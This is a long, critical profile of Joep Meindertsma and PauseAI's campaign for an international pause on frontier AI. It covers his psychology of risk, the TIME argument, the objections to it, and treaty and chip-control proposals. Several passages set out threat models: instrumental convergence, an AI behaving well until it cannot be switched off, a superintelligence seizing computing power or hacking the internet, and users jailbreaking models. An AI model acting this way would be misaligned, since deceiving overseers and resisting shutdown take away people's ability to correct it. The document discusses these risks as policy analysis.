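# Joep Meindertsma and PauseAI's campaign to pause frontier AI

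## Founding PauseAI and the psychology of facing extinction risk (to 2023)

Joep Meindertsma is a Dutch software entrepreneur who founded the campaign group PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He wants governments to agree on an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems until developers can build them safely and democratic institutions can keep them under control. Existing systems and smaller ones would stay legal. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he now chairs the global organisation's board, and Maxime Fournes is its chief executive.

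Before 2023 Meindertsma worked on databases and web software. He co-founded Argu, an open-source "e-democracy" platform meant to involve people in public decision-making, and became chief executive of Ontola, a software firm that aims to give people more control over their data. He was also developing Atomic Data, a specification for modelling and exchanging data, and software that implements it. These details come from the notes to Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it safely?* (2024), a podcast interview in which he told the host, Spencer Greenberg, how he came to the cause. He was not an AI researcher, and he has said that his software background is why he dwells on AI's potential for hacking.

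Meindertsma wants to pause frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the spring of 2023 that meant above all GPT-4, the language model that the American company OpenAI had just released. Will Petillo, a PauseAI volunteer, confirmed on Into AI Safety's *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo* that the group means the biggest models from the big-name companies. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at practically every task. Greenberg objected that intelligence is not a single quantity, since GPT-4 already knew more than any human but was still less intelligent than most people in other ways. Meindertsma agreed. He described a circular chart with a spike for each ability, on which a superintelligence would have longer spikes than people for nearly every ability. He added that a system could become dangerous much earlier if it excelled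 at the wrong few abilities.

Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend. In a July 2025 interview, Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, Meindertsma illustrated it with a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate pi. Such a machine might seize all the world's computing power without malice towards anyone. Meindertsma thinks that building a superintelligence before solving alignment would create an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

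### From a book to a street protest

Meindertsma first encountered the idea that AI could cause human extinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For about seven years it was just one of his interests. The danger seemed abstract, and he assumed that it would not arrive in his lifetime and that somebody else would fix it. In *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, a dialogue he and Igor Ivanov published soon after Britain's AI summit of November 2023, he said he had decided during those years against working on AI safety and now regretted it. Ivanov is a psychotherapist who treats people in the AI safety field and also does research on AI governance.

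GPT-4's release in March 2023 ended Meindertsma's detachment. He began to visualise how things could go wrong in his own life, and for perhaps two months he cried every few days. He described this to Ivanov in 2023 and on Clearer Thinking in April 2024, both times comparing it to grief and to learning that one has a disease that will probably be fatal. Both accounts are retrospective, but they agree closely. If he remembers the two months correctly, they took up most of the time between GPT-4's release and the start of PauseAI in May 2023.

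Also in March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By late May it had more than 27,000 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Meindertsma adopted the demand but dropped the time limit. Petillo recalls that PauseAI at first kept the letter's six-month request, but he joined about half a year after the founding and said he did not know the early history exactly. The announcement of the first protest already called for a pause "until we are sufficiently prepared", without specifying a length.

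By June Meindertsma had put his job on hold. Khatsenkova (2023), in *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, reported that the group had nearly 300 members and quoted him as seeing "a real chance" that someone would invent a superintelligent machine within a couple of months. Nobody did, but he hadn't put a number on the chance, so that alone does little to refute him. The short horizon matters to his biography because he gave it as his reason for dropping the database work at once.

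The first protest was held at lunchtime on 23 May 2023 at the Microsoft Innovation Center, Rue Montoyer 51, Brussels, which PauseAI elsewhere calls Microsoft's lobbying office. In its announcement, PauseAI (2023) said it chose the site because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing Google and Anthropic. Meindertsma later gave Greenberg another reason, which the announcement does not mention: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to speak there. The volunteers wanted governments, and the European Union in particular, to hold a summit on AI risk and impose a pause, because they thought neither companies nor countries would stop alone.

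Eleven months later, Meindertsma remembered seven people at the protest. Politico covered it the next day under the headline "The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels", and the article's web address gives the number as five. Politico's figure is probably more reliable because it was recorded sooner, though people may have come and gone. At this first public appearance, PauseAI's members stood on a pavement and talked to a reporter for half an hour about the end of humanity.

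### Why the warning is hard to take in

Meindertsma had accepted the argument for seven years without feeling anything, and he draws on that experience to explain other people's indifference. He told Ivanov that the biggest challenge in AI safety may be less to understand the problem than to get people to internalise it. The longest statement of this view is PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, an unsigned essay on the group's website.

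Meindertsma very probably wrote the page. One passage is in the first person ("As I'm writing this, I'm feeling stressed and anxious"), at least one PauseAI volunteer has called it Joep's page, and it makes the same comparison with a deadly diagnosis that he makes in interviews. However, he told Greenberg that he felt sadness about AI rather than anxiety, which fits less well. Other members may also have edited the text. The page treats May 2023 as very recent, so it must have been written soon after PauseAI was founded.

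In the essay, PauseAI argues that existential risk is hard to bring up, believe, understand and act on. It is hard to bring up because people laugh, as they did on camera the first time the subject came up in the White House. The AI researcher Jeff Clune recalled that admitting to worry was once almost dangerous for a career. Politicians also fear getting a technical subject wrong in public.

Most of the essay deals with belief. Normalcy bias is the tendency to underestimate a disaster and expect life to go on as usual. PauseAI says about 80 percent of people show signs of it during disasters, and gives two examples. During the attacks of 11 September 2001, survivors in the towers waited six minutes on average before leaving, some waited half an hour, and around a thousand first shut down their computers or finished other office tasks. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986,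 the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that it would blow up if its seals failed, but he could not persuade the managers with the power to stop the launch.

The people in the towers were slow to react to a disaster already under way, whereas with AI the question is whether to prepare for something without precedent. *Normalcy bias*, a note on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a closer parallel, in which a society used to small hazards comes to treat them as the worst that can happen. For instance, once defences stop the regular minor floods, people build on the flood plain, where the rare major flood will reach them.

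Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas, which people relieve by rejecting the new idea or explaining it away. The warning about AI conflicts with the comfortable beliefs that technology serves us, that sensible people are in charge, and that one's children will grow old. It is easier to conclude that the scientists are paid by technology companies or belong to a cult. Meindertsma described the mechanism to Ivanov as a network of thoughts that accepts a new one only if it fits. People readily believe someone who says he will eat cornflakes tomorrow, but they resist being told that flying spirits will murder them in their sleep, because believing it would mean changing so many of their other beliefs. He thinks resistance is greatest when the new idea obliges a person to do something.

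People also deny death or compartmentalise it, knowing about it but keeping it away from the rest of their lives. Ivanov pointed out that nobody disputes their own mortality, yet most people avoid thinking about it, so avoidance does not require disbelief. AI researchers also have professional pride. PauseAI quotes Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, on why he came to the danger so late. He says it is hard on the ego to accept that decades of one's own work might threaten humanity, and he thinks he did not want to look too closely. This is the best evidence in the essay because Bengio is explaining his own former disbelief, while the other examples only guess at someone else's. It is still one man's reconstruction, made after he had changed his mind.

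The risk is hard to understand for more ordinary reasons. Newcomers tend to think they could solve alignment with a stop button or Asimov's three laws of robotics, or by raising the AI like a child. They expect a very intelligent machine to be wise and kind as well, and specialists' jargon keeps them from learning why it might not be. Acting on the risk is hard because a superintelligence does not trigger inborn fears the way heights or sharp teeth do, and because people's feelings do not grow with the number of victims, which is called scope insensitivity. PauseAI responds by multiplying the probability by the number of deaths, arguing that a 1 percent chance of losing all eight billion people should weigh as much as the certain death of 80 million.

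Meindertsma told Ivanov that to conclude AI might kill everyone, a person has to be able to play with frightening hypotheticals without feeling bad. He argued that AI safety research therefore selects for people who compartmentalise, and that the same ability keeps them from taking their own conclusion to heart. This explanation fits his own seven years well, but it fits Ivanov's clients poorly, since most of them are anxious about extinction and some are too anxious to work. People who see a therapist are hardly typical either, and Ivanov acknowledged that his sample was small and biased, but neither man had better evidence.

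His second claim is that people accept terrible news more readily when it comes with something to do. Someone who hears about extinction and thinks "I'm not a politician or a safety researcher" feels powerless and escapes that feeling through denial. Greenberg compared this with the case of a customer who learns that a clothes shop relies on child labour, but who can at least shop elsewhere. PauseAI offers protests and letters to representatives as things people can do, and Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that such an offer "maybe" makes them more likely to believe the news. The "maybe" is appropriate, because he cited no test of the idea. If he is right, people would also believe a false alarm more readily when it came with something to do.

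### Disbelief and error

The whole theory has the same problem. PauseAI writes that "the correct explanation is that AI is in fact dangerous" and then asks why people prefer other explanations. The psychology doesn't support that first claim. Bias can make people reject a true warning, but people also reject warnings because they are false, and an observer would find it hard to tell which is happening. In Meindertsma's own example, people who refuse to believe in murderous flying spirits are right. The essay concedes that everyone who has so far predicted the end of the world has been wrong, and asks readers to be patient with people who doubt the new prediction for that reason. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction, but it is still a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on fear.

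Meindertsma also applies "coping" too broadly. In the dialogue with Ivanov, he used it to explain the views of people who think dangerous AI is far off, people who expect it to be safe by default, and even the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who by Meindertsma's account regards replacement by machines as a good outcome. These positions contradict one another, so attributing them all to coping doesn't help determine which, if any, is mistaken. When Corporate Crime Reporter raised the journalist Karen Hao's view that human-level AI was unlikely to arrive soon, he again said that this "could be a form of coping". He also argued that skulls have to fit through the birth canal and computers do not, that silicon is faster than nerve cells, and that the models keep improving. These claims can be checked, but most of them are reasons to think human-level AI is possible, and Hao, as the interviewer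 relayed her view, only doubted that it would arrive soon.

Some of the disagreement is about priorities. Khatsenkova cited critics who thought in 2023 that AI was still too underdeveloped to threaten humanity's existence, and that biased and incorrect answers were the bigger problem. Meindertsma told Greenberg that people were more worried than he had expected, citing a survey with roughly three-to-one support for a treaty banning superintelligence, but he accepted that most of them seldom think about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) later reported research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. People might rank it last out of denial, or because they sensibly attend to more immediate problems first.

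Worried people have biases too. According to the introduction to the Ivanov dialogue, both speakers are "doomers", and doomers have their own unhealthy coping mechanisms and delusions, which a pair of sceptics would have found easier to spot. Ivanov gave the example that believing everyone will die makes people depressed, and depressed people are more ready to believe it. In remarks that Khatsenkova quoted in June 2023, Meindertsma saw a real chance of superintelligence within months and said he was quite scared. He described his fear as a result of this forecast, but the fear may also have influenced the forecast.

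Another bias may affect the essay's arithmetic. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people write the stakes as powers of ten but the probability as an ordinary percentage. A truly tiny percentage needs so many zeros that it looks absurd, so they choose one that looks reasonable, and multiplying it by the stakes gives a large result. The post suggests one could argue that AI safety work has less than a 10<sup>-50</sup> chance of being effective, but that would take far more certainty than anyone has about a new technology. Still, the essay's figure of 80 million deaths depends entirely on the 1 percent probability, which it offers only as a supposition. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* notes that many of the experiments behind claims of bias failed when other psychologists repeated them, so both sides need some care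 with such explanations. The same post maintains that some of the better-supported biases do impair judgement about AI.

Meindertsma has also examined his own psychology. He told Ivanov that his main motive was a feeling of responsibility, so strong that a badly written email to a politician seemed to put lives at risk. He also wondered about other motives. The subject fascinated him, and his own database software felt less worth working on because he expected AI to build better databases within a few years.

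Feeling the danger may not make people more effective. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, describes campaigners who mistake urgency for seriousness and move between short-lived projects. Some people drawn to PauseAI's American sister organisation, for example, grow frustrated with protests because protests take so much cooperation. Meindertsma, by contrast, told Ivanov that he enjoyed campaigning far less than programming and would campaign more if he liked it better. He also said that he sometimes had to hide from the truth to function.

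## His case for a pause and the objections to it (from 2023)

On 20 July 2023, two months after the first protest, TIME published *An AI Pause Is Humanity's Best Bet For Preventing Extinction*, in which Meindertsma set out his reasoning. He wrote it with Otto Barten, director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to reduce existential risk by informing public debate. In an April 2024 interview with Clearer Thinking, Meindertsma added several arguments and responded to most of the standard objections.

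### The argument in TIME

Barten and Meindertsma begin with human-level AI, which they define as AI that can do a broad range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Those tasks include AI research, so such a system could help build a better one, which would be better at AI research too, and repeating this could lead to a superintelligence. They say that science has established no limit to this "intelligence explosion", which is true, but science has not established that it would be fast either. PauseAI's unsigned page *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think* allows for both speeds. Each round might take weeks, since training the language model GPT-3 took 34 days, or minutes if an AI could improve itself without retraining. The slow version fits better with the rest of Meindertsma's case. He thinks governments can enforce a pause because powerful AI needs enormous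 numbers of scarce chips, and the same need would hold back an AI trying to improve itself, unless it could steal computing power.

A superintelligence could probably carry out whatever goal it had, and that goal might come from a malicious person, careless wording or a fault in training. Barten and Meindertsma imagine it hacking much of the internet, flooding social media with convincing falsehoods, or paying people to do what it needs. It could drive humans extinct without meaning to, as humans do to animal species while growing food.

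The essay gives little reason to expect that most goals would lead there. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* gives a reason, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Whether a system's goal is to calculate pi or cure cancer, it will do better if it has more resources, stays switched on and keeps anyone from changing that goal. A machine that understood this would also have a reason to behave well until nobody could switch it off.

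The AI companies' answer is alignment, but Barten and Meindertsma think it fails in two ways. First, developers cannot reliably make large neural networks do what anyone wants, because a model trained on limited data may pursue a different goal in the real world. Second, even if developers could do this, people do not agree on values. What OpenAI's Sam Altman wants from a superintelligence may differ completely from what a textile worker in Bangladesh wants. Democracy is the best method so far for combining people's preferences, but Barten and Meindertsma doubt that existing political systems, or perhaps any system, could control such a machine. PauseAI therefore asks for democratic control as well as safety, since an AI that did exactly what its operator wanted would give that operator enormous power.

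Barten and Meindertsma also argue that competition rewards haste. By their account, OpenAI spent seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4 and published a detailed safety report, after which a panicked Google released PaLM 2 without mentioning similar tests. Haste worries them so much because people usually solve hard problems by trial and error, but the first trial of an uncontrolled superintelligence could leave no chance for a second.

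Greenberg countered that Altman might want to reach safe AI by building a version, finding its faults and fixing them in the next. Meindertsma thought market pressure explained the releases better. He added that training runs are so expensive that each new model has to be a large jump, and that the companies themselves cannot predict what it will be able to do. Since then, developers have gone far beyond GPT-4 without losing control of the world. That counts in favour of trial and error for systems that people can still correct, but it does not show what would happen with the first system they could not correct. PauseAI did not predict an early disaster either, and says in its *FAQ* that current models are not an existential threat and that most of the next ones probably won't be.

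Barten and Meindertsma conclude that governments should prohibit training any model likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. They present the choice as either pausing at a safe level or continuing indefinitely, but a government could also continue for now and commit to stopping later. To rule out that option, Meindertsma needs a reason to stop early, and he gave one to Greenberg.

### Reversibility and the 1 percent threshold

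He said it makes sense to risk pausing too early, because a democratic society can "press play" again whenever it likes, but nobody can undo a superhuman intelligence. He accepted that doing so would sacrifice valuable innovation, and he was willing to run a risk of up to 1 percent before stopping. In April 2024, he believed the chance of the next training run producing an AI at a dangerous level was already higher than that.

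If each run had an independent 1 percent chance of producing such an AI, the chance of at least one in *n* runs would be 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 10 percent after ten runs and 50 percent after 69. A risk that seems tolerable for one run may therefore not be tolerable over many. However, he gave no calculation for the 1 percent, and the run that followed his remark did not end in catastrophe, as one would expect on almost any estimate.

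PauseAI's essay on the psychology of extinction also uses 1 percent, but as the chance that everyone dies, which gives the 80 million expected deaths mentioned earlier (0.01 × 8 billion). The 1 percent Meindertsma gave Greenberg was the chance of creating a dangerous AI. If such an AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, his figure would amount to 8 million expected deaths.

The result also depends on the probability used. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used comparable cases to make starting estimates of the chance of extinction by AI, which ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. For eight billion people, that range gives 800,000 to 1.3 billion expected deaths. The calculation also assumes that a gamble is exactly as bad as its average outcome. Many people would consider this gamble worse, which helps PauseAI's case, because civilisation could recover from 80 million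 deaths but not from eight billion. PauseAI notes that its calculation leaves out future generations.

Estimating the value of a pause requires multiplying the lives at stake by the *reduction* in risk, not the total risk, and subtracting the harm caused by the delay. If pausing cut the risk from 1 percent to half a percent, it would save 40 million expected lives. About 60 million people die every year, so if advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. With these illustrative numbers, a short pause is worthwhile, but a pause of seven years would cancel the gain.

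Meindertsma's own estimate of the risk is much higher than 1 percent. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* collects people's estimates of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe or extinction. According to the note beside his name, "the remaining 60%" consists largely of "we can pause", which implies an estimate of about 40 percent. Most of his optimism therefore depends on his campaign succeeding, so his estimate for a world without a pause must be far higher.

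PauseAI more often cites a survey of AI researchers whose average answer was about 14 percent, and asks who would board a plane if its engineers gave it that chance of crashing. A minority of high answers pulls up that average. The median was 5 percent, though few people would board at those odds either. The comparison is weaker in that aircraft engineers can base their figure on tests and earlier crashes. PauseAI acknowledges that AI researchers may lean towards optimism and safety specialists towards pessimism. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that leading researchers were assigning odds of 10 or 20 percent to an AI catastrophe, and sometimes far more. Such numbers make a 1 percent threshold look cautious, but they are opinions about something that has never happened.

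### Cheap hacking and slow patching

In the scenario Meindertsma describes in most detail, an AI that need not be superintelligent finds zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Finding one takes scarce skill, and he put the price at about $100,000. If an AI could find them for a few cents, most people would use it to repair software, but a few would use it to break in, and they would have time to act because patching existing systems takes weeks on average. PauseAI's *Cybersecurity risks from frontier AI models* adds that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all. In the worst case, someone combines many such flaws into a virus that can infect almost any computer, and payments, transport and power fail together.

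PauseAI says this can happen only if an AI gains the ability, the wrong people get hold of it, and defenders do not patch in time. Experts considered the resulting collapse of society extremely unlikely, according to Meaker's (2023) Wired profile of Meindertsma, *Meet the AI protest group campaigning against human extinction*.

In its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore said that frontier models can reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an attack from months to hours, and warned that attackers could misuse this ability.

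Patching is as slow as he feared. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* concludes that fixing flaws weeks or months after disclosure cannot keep up with AI agents that make thousands of moves in succession. Patches can also help attackers, a drawback he did not mention. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, which they can then exploit against anyone who has not installed the patch.

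The collapse has not come. Meindertsma was right about the mechanism, and the experts have so far been right about the outcome.

One reason may be that defenders have the same tools. *The AI security landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, stresses that systems able to find zero-days can help both attackers and defenders. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges the American government to help companies find and patch flaws before attackers reach them. PauseAI had proposed something similar as a fallback. It preferred that no one train a model that can find zero-days, but if someone did, it wanted the developer to use the model to warn software maintainers, guard it closely and release it only after they had had time to patch. By 2026 such models already existed, so only the fallback was still possible for them.

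### Testing before release

Most governments and companies that take these dangers seriously have relied on testing models before release. Meindertsma told Greenberg that he welcomed such tests but thought them insufficient, mainly because they come too late. A model that could hack every system in the world is dangerous as soon as it exists on a company's servers. Someone might steal or leak it, as happened with Meta's Llama, or something might go wrong in the lab. The tests may also miss abilities. A model that passes can gain new ones when people connect it to other software or give it a long-term memory, as they did with GPT-4.

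These are good reasons to test during training and to guard models before release. They support a halt only if testing and security cannot become good enough.

Responsible scaling policies are meant to deal with part of this problem. In them, AI companies commit to strengthening their safeguards as models become more capable, and to stopping if the safeguards fall behind. Meindertsma's remarks to Greenberg were about testing, not these policies. His complaint that tests come too late has less force against a policy that can halt training, but his complaint that tests miss things applies fully, because a company has to notice the danger before it stops. The policies also rely on companies to pause voluntarily when their safeguards fail. Meindertsma told Corporate Crime Reporter in 2025, "We cannot expect any individual company to pause voluntarily", since it would fall behind its rivals.

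People who share his fears disagree about responsible scaling policies. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* calls them a nice attempt at committing to specific practices but says they can be expected to do harm by default. It proposes starting instead from the risk management that other industries use. Defenders reply that the policies specify what would trigger a stop, while people calling for a pause often leave this vague.

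### What would count as safe

The most serious weakness in Meindertsma's position is its vagueness about when the pause should end. He told Greenberg that it should last until developers can build "provably safe" AI, with a mathematical guarantee that it will not escape control or help anyone make biological or cyber weapons. Greenberg asked how this could work for a system that repairs software, which has to find flaws but cannot know whether the person asking owns the code. Meindertsma called this a very good point. He said he was not convinced that anyone could build a provably safe AI, had no idea how to do it and did not know exactly how to define it.

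Meindertsma fell back on the claim that current models are "provably not safe", because users have tricked virtually every one of them into breaking its own rules. Greenberg answered that a flashlight isn't provably safe either, since someone could use it to kill, and that what matters is how much harm is possible. Meindertsma agreed that he did not know where to set the limit. He suggested that it might be enough for an AI to be unable to escape human control, and that mathematicians and safety specialists could work out a standard.

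An entrepreneur might complain that this leaves the industry uncertain about its future. Meindertsma again replied that a pause is reversible, but it is reversible only if someone can meet the conditions for ending it. If provable safety is impossible, a pause until AI is provably safe is a permanent ban. The conditions Barten and Meindertsma set in TIME are no easier to meet. Regulators would have to be convinced that a model will not cause an uncontrolled intelligence explosion or a takeover, which they could at least judge. But Barten and Meindertsma also want developers to address the unforeseen side effects of putting humanity's values into practice, even though they say earlier in the article that nobody can foresee them.

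His concessions mean that he has argued for starting a pause without being able to say how it would end, though they do not show that continuing is safe. He admitted to Greenberg that the proposal was "a bit vague".

### How capable and how soon

He has a better answer to the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity. He accepts this but thinks that a few of the wrong abilities would be dangerous enough, and the cybersecurity evidence supports him. But if the danger lies in particular abilities, a government could restrict those and leave the rest alone. Meindertsma answered that nobody can predict which abilities a training run will produce, so the law should set a general threshold and treat everything above it as dangerous. Such a rule is easier to apply, but it will also stop models that would have been harmless.

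Many sceptics accept that dangerous AI is possible but doubt that it is near. Meindertsma replied to Greenberg that researchers had been quickly bringing forward their estimates of when AI would surpass people. He also argued that development has to stop before the most likely date, because waiting until the median forecast date leaves an even chance of being too late.

PauseAI's page on timelines makes the same case less carefully. It reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their expected date for a weak form of general AI from 2057 to 2026 in about three years. It then says this AI has already arrived, although by its own count GPT-4 had met only two of the four criteria. It also cites a former OpenAI researcher's estimate of a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive in 2024, which it did not.

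Still, forecasters have more often underestimated the speed of AI progress. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that it did so in July of that year. The claim that dangerous AI is far off has therefore become a weak reason to do nothing. Meindertsma's reply to it has aged well, though superintelligence did not arrive within months, as he feared in June 2023 that it might.

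Meindertsma and PauseAI both name thresholds at which they think the danger changes. PauseAI's thresholds are an AI that hacks better than the best hackers and one that does AI research better than Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Meindertsma told Corporate Crime Reporter that the group's main goal was to keep AI from becoming able to "meaningfully contribute" to AI research. That threshold is much lower, and it is vague, since engineers at AI companies were already using their own models to write code when he said it.

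The prediction that people would lose to a superintelligence also needs support. In TIME, Barten and Meindertsma compared it to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, whose moves we cannot predict although we know he will win. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that we know this from Carlsen's earlier games, whereas people and AI have never fought a war. The commenter added that the cleverer side can start from a worse position, giving the examples of being able to beat a chess program that began without its queen and losing to an angry bear despite having a PhD. An unnamed user replied that AI would start with its own advantages in knowledge and speed, and asked what could count as proof short of a catastrophe. The objection succeeds because the chess comparison illustrates the conclusion without giving any reason to believe it. The reply does give reasons, but they would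 have to be convincing without the comparison.

An article in Scientific American starts from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to wipe out. Being widely spread would help people survive an epidemic or a war, but it would help less in the scenario Meindertsma considers most likely, in which machines build factories that gradually take up the land, energy and clean air, as road builders destroy an anthill without noticing it. He told Corporate Crime Reporter that he would not bet on any one scenario.

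### An AI for everyone

"Effective accelerationists", who want faster AI development, argue that power would be safest if everyone had their own superintelligence. Meindertsma thinks such a world would be extremely unstable, because someone would use their AI to seize land or disable the others, and soon only one would remain. Greenberg agreed, unless people had first learned to constrain the systems very well. Meindertsma concluded that accelerationists who want to spread power should also support a pause, because it would give society time to work out how to do so.

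Neither man showed that many superintelligences would collapse into one rather than keep one another in check. But Meindertsma has the stronger argument, because the accelerationist plan needs them to keep the peace from the first day, and his argument needs only one owner to break it. His own alternative has the opposite fault of concentrating power. He told Greenberg that it would probably be much safer to let a single international organisation do all further frontier work, and admitted that if it succeeded it would "quite literally" have all the power in the world. He preferred that to a company having it, provided the organisation was under democratic control. The TIME essay expresses doubt that such control is achievable.

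The argument about superintelligences does not settle what to do about today's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. PauseAI's more practical argument here is that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so if it turns out to be good at hacking, attackers have it before defenders have finished patching. PauseAI would allow release only after extensive testing, and only for models without dangerous abilities. Barten and Meindertsma complained in 2023 that the open-source model Orca had reached ChatGPT's level without any safety analysis. Aspen Digital reported in 2026 that open-weight models now process most of the text that AI systems handle in commercial use, and that six of the seven best open-weight models in early July were Chinese. A pause could stop stronger ones from appearing, but it would not remove those that people have already downloaded.

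### Whether a pause could backfire

Some critics fear AI as much as Meindertsma does but think a pause might increase the danger. If governments stop large training runs while chips improve and researchers find better methods, the first model trained after the pause could be a bigger jump than any before it. Meindertsma himself warned Greenberg about large, unpredictable jumps. *We're not ready* shares the worry about AI and favours responsible scaling policies, but guesses that at least one form of pause would be bad.

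Barten and Meindertsma partly anticipated this. They propose lowering the limit on computing as methods improve, and regulating hardware in the longer term, which would keep the pause from weakening. Preventing a jump after the pause would also require governments to raise the limit again in small steps, which the essay does not discuss. The other common fear is that careful developers would stop while reckless ones carried on. Meindertsma agrees that this would happen under a badly designed pause, and his answer depends on controlling the supply of chips.

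Another objection is that a pause would mean going without the benefits of AI. PauseAI replies in *AI Risks and Pause Counterarguments* that AI could be very beneficial, and that more time would help people learn to build it safely. This answers someone who sees only benefits, but people who accept the risk and think it small will still want to know how long they would have to wait.

Barten himself later proposed a conditional treaty. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem* explains that many people find PauseAI's immediate halt politically unpalatable, because the missing pieces of human-level AI may take a long time to arrive. A conditional treaty imposes little burden until the danger is near, and it avoids stopping too early. But someone has to recognise the danger early enough to act, and Meindertsma wants to stop now because he doesn't think anyone can do that reliably.

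## The treaty proposal and its enforcement through chips (2024 to 2026)

To stop now, as Meindertsma wants, governments would need an agreement that also binds their rivals. PauseAI describes one in the *PauseAI Proposal*, an unsigned document it revises from time to time. In the 9 October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) urges individual countries to act immediately, above all the United States, where nearly all the leading AI companies are based. It does not expect any country to give up its advantage for long while others continue, so it wants leaders to negotiate a treaty at a summit and every UN member to sign it.

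### What the treaty would require

The treaty would set up an international AI safety agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need its approval for any new training run above a certain size, and PauseAI suggests a threshold of 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They would need approval again before deploying the model, after testers had looked for dangerous capabilities.

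The treaty is stricter about general systems more powerful than GPT-4, which nobody may train without a guarantee that they are safe. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, if its training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (single arithmetic operations), or if its capabilities are likely to exceed GPT-4's. Narrow systems, such as those that help diagnose cancer from images, are exempt. PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case the ban would be permanent. If developers solve it, the treaty would still require strong democratic control.

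The two size limits are a thousandfold apart. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, so the agency would have to license many harmless models as well as block the dangerous ones. The capability test requires a prediction of a model's abilities before training starts, yet Meindertsma argues that nobody can predict which abilities a training run will produce. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that PauseAI admits this part may be hard to enforce.

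PauseAI also proposes two measures that would slow development indirectly: banning training on copyrighted material and holding developers liable for crimes people commit with their systems. It also considers a future in which someone could train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. Tracking large chip purchases would no longer help then, so it suggests limiting the publication of more efficient algorithms and limiting progress in hardware, including lithography, chip design, photonic chips and quantum computers.

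In 2024 PauseAI thought states could enforce the limits on publication the way they enforce bans on illegal pornography. By April 2026, PauseAI (2026) was comparing the limits to restrictions on dangerous biological research. That is a closer match, but a censor would still have to recognise the danger in time to stop publication. PauseAI's own example, the Transformer, is the design behind nearly all recent progress in AI, but its inventors introduced it in a 2017 paper about machine translation.

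In February 2025, PauseAI (2025) also called the pause "temporary", although it kept the clause under which training might never resume. Instead of comparing models' capabilities with GPT-4's, it now used a score of 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. A score is easier to check, but it does not show whether a model can break into computers. PauseAI also decided that ordinary treaty-making was too slow and too easy to veto, so it asked for a fast process that would include the United States and China and that no single country could block. If both countries are crucial, however, either could still block it in practice.

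The April 2026 version would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of even a safe superhuman AI, including because they object to the instructions or values its makers had given it. This is PauseAI's most concrete response to the worry in the TIME essay that people do not agree on values, though a veto can only block values that many countries reject and does not lead them to shared ones.

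### From Zeiss to Nvidia

To enforce any of this, the agency would need to know who was training what. PauseAI's answer is compute governance, which means controlling AI development by tracking or restricting the chips it needs. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* explains that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia chips that cost about $10,000 each. That is about $250 million of hardware, which is hard to hide, and very few companies can supply it.

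The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors and lenses for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML builds the EUV machines and is the only company that sells them. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture chips for many companies, including the American company Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025) puts Nvidia's share of its market as high as 84 percent and TSMC's share of the most advanced chips above 90 percent. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make its most modern forms.

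Meindertsma described this chain to Corporate Crime Reporter in July 2025 and concluded that governance was "very much feasible". He argued that a superintelligence is probably harder to build than a nuclear bomb, and that the world can prevent countries from building bombs. The newsletter Slow Boring had suggested using ASML in 2022, before PauseAI existed, as a way around the problem that nobody can regulate all the world's AI researchers.

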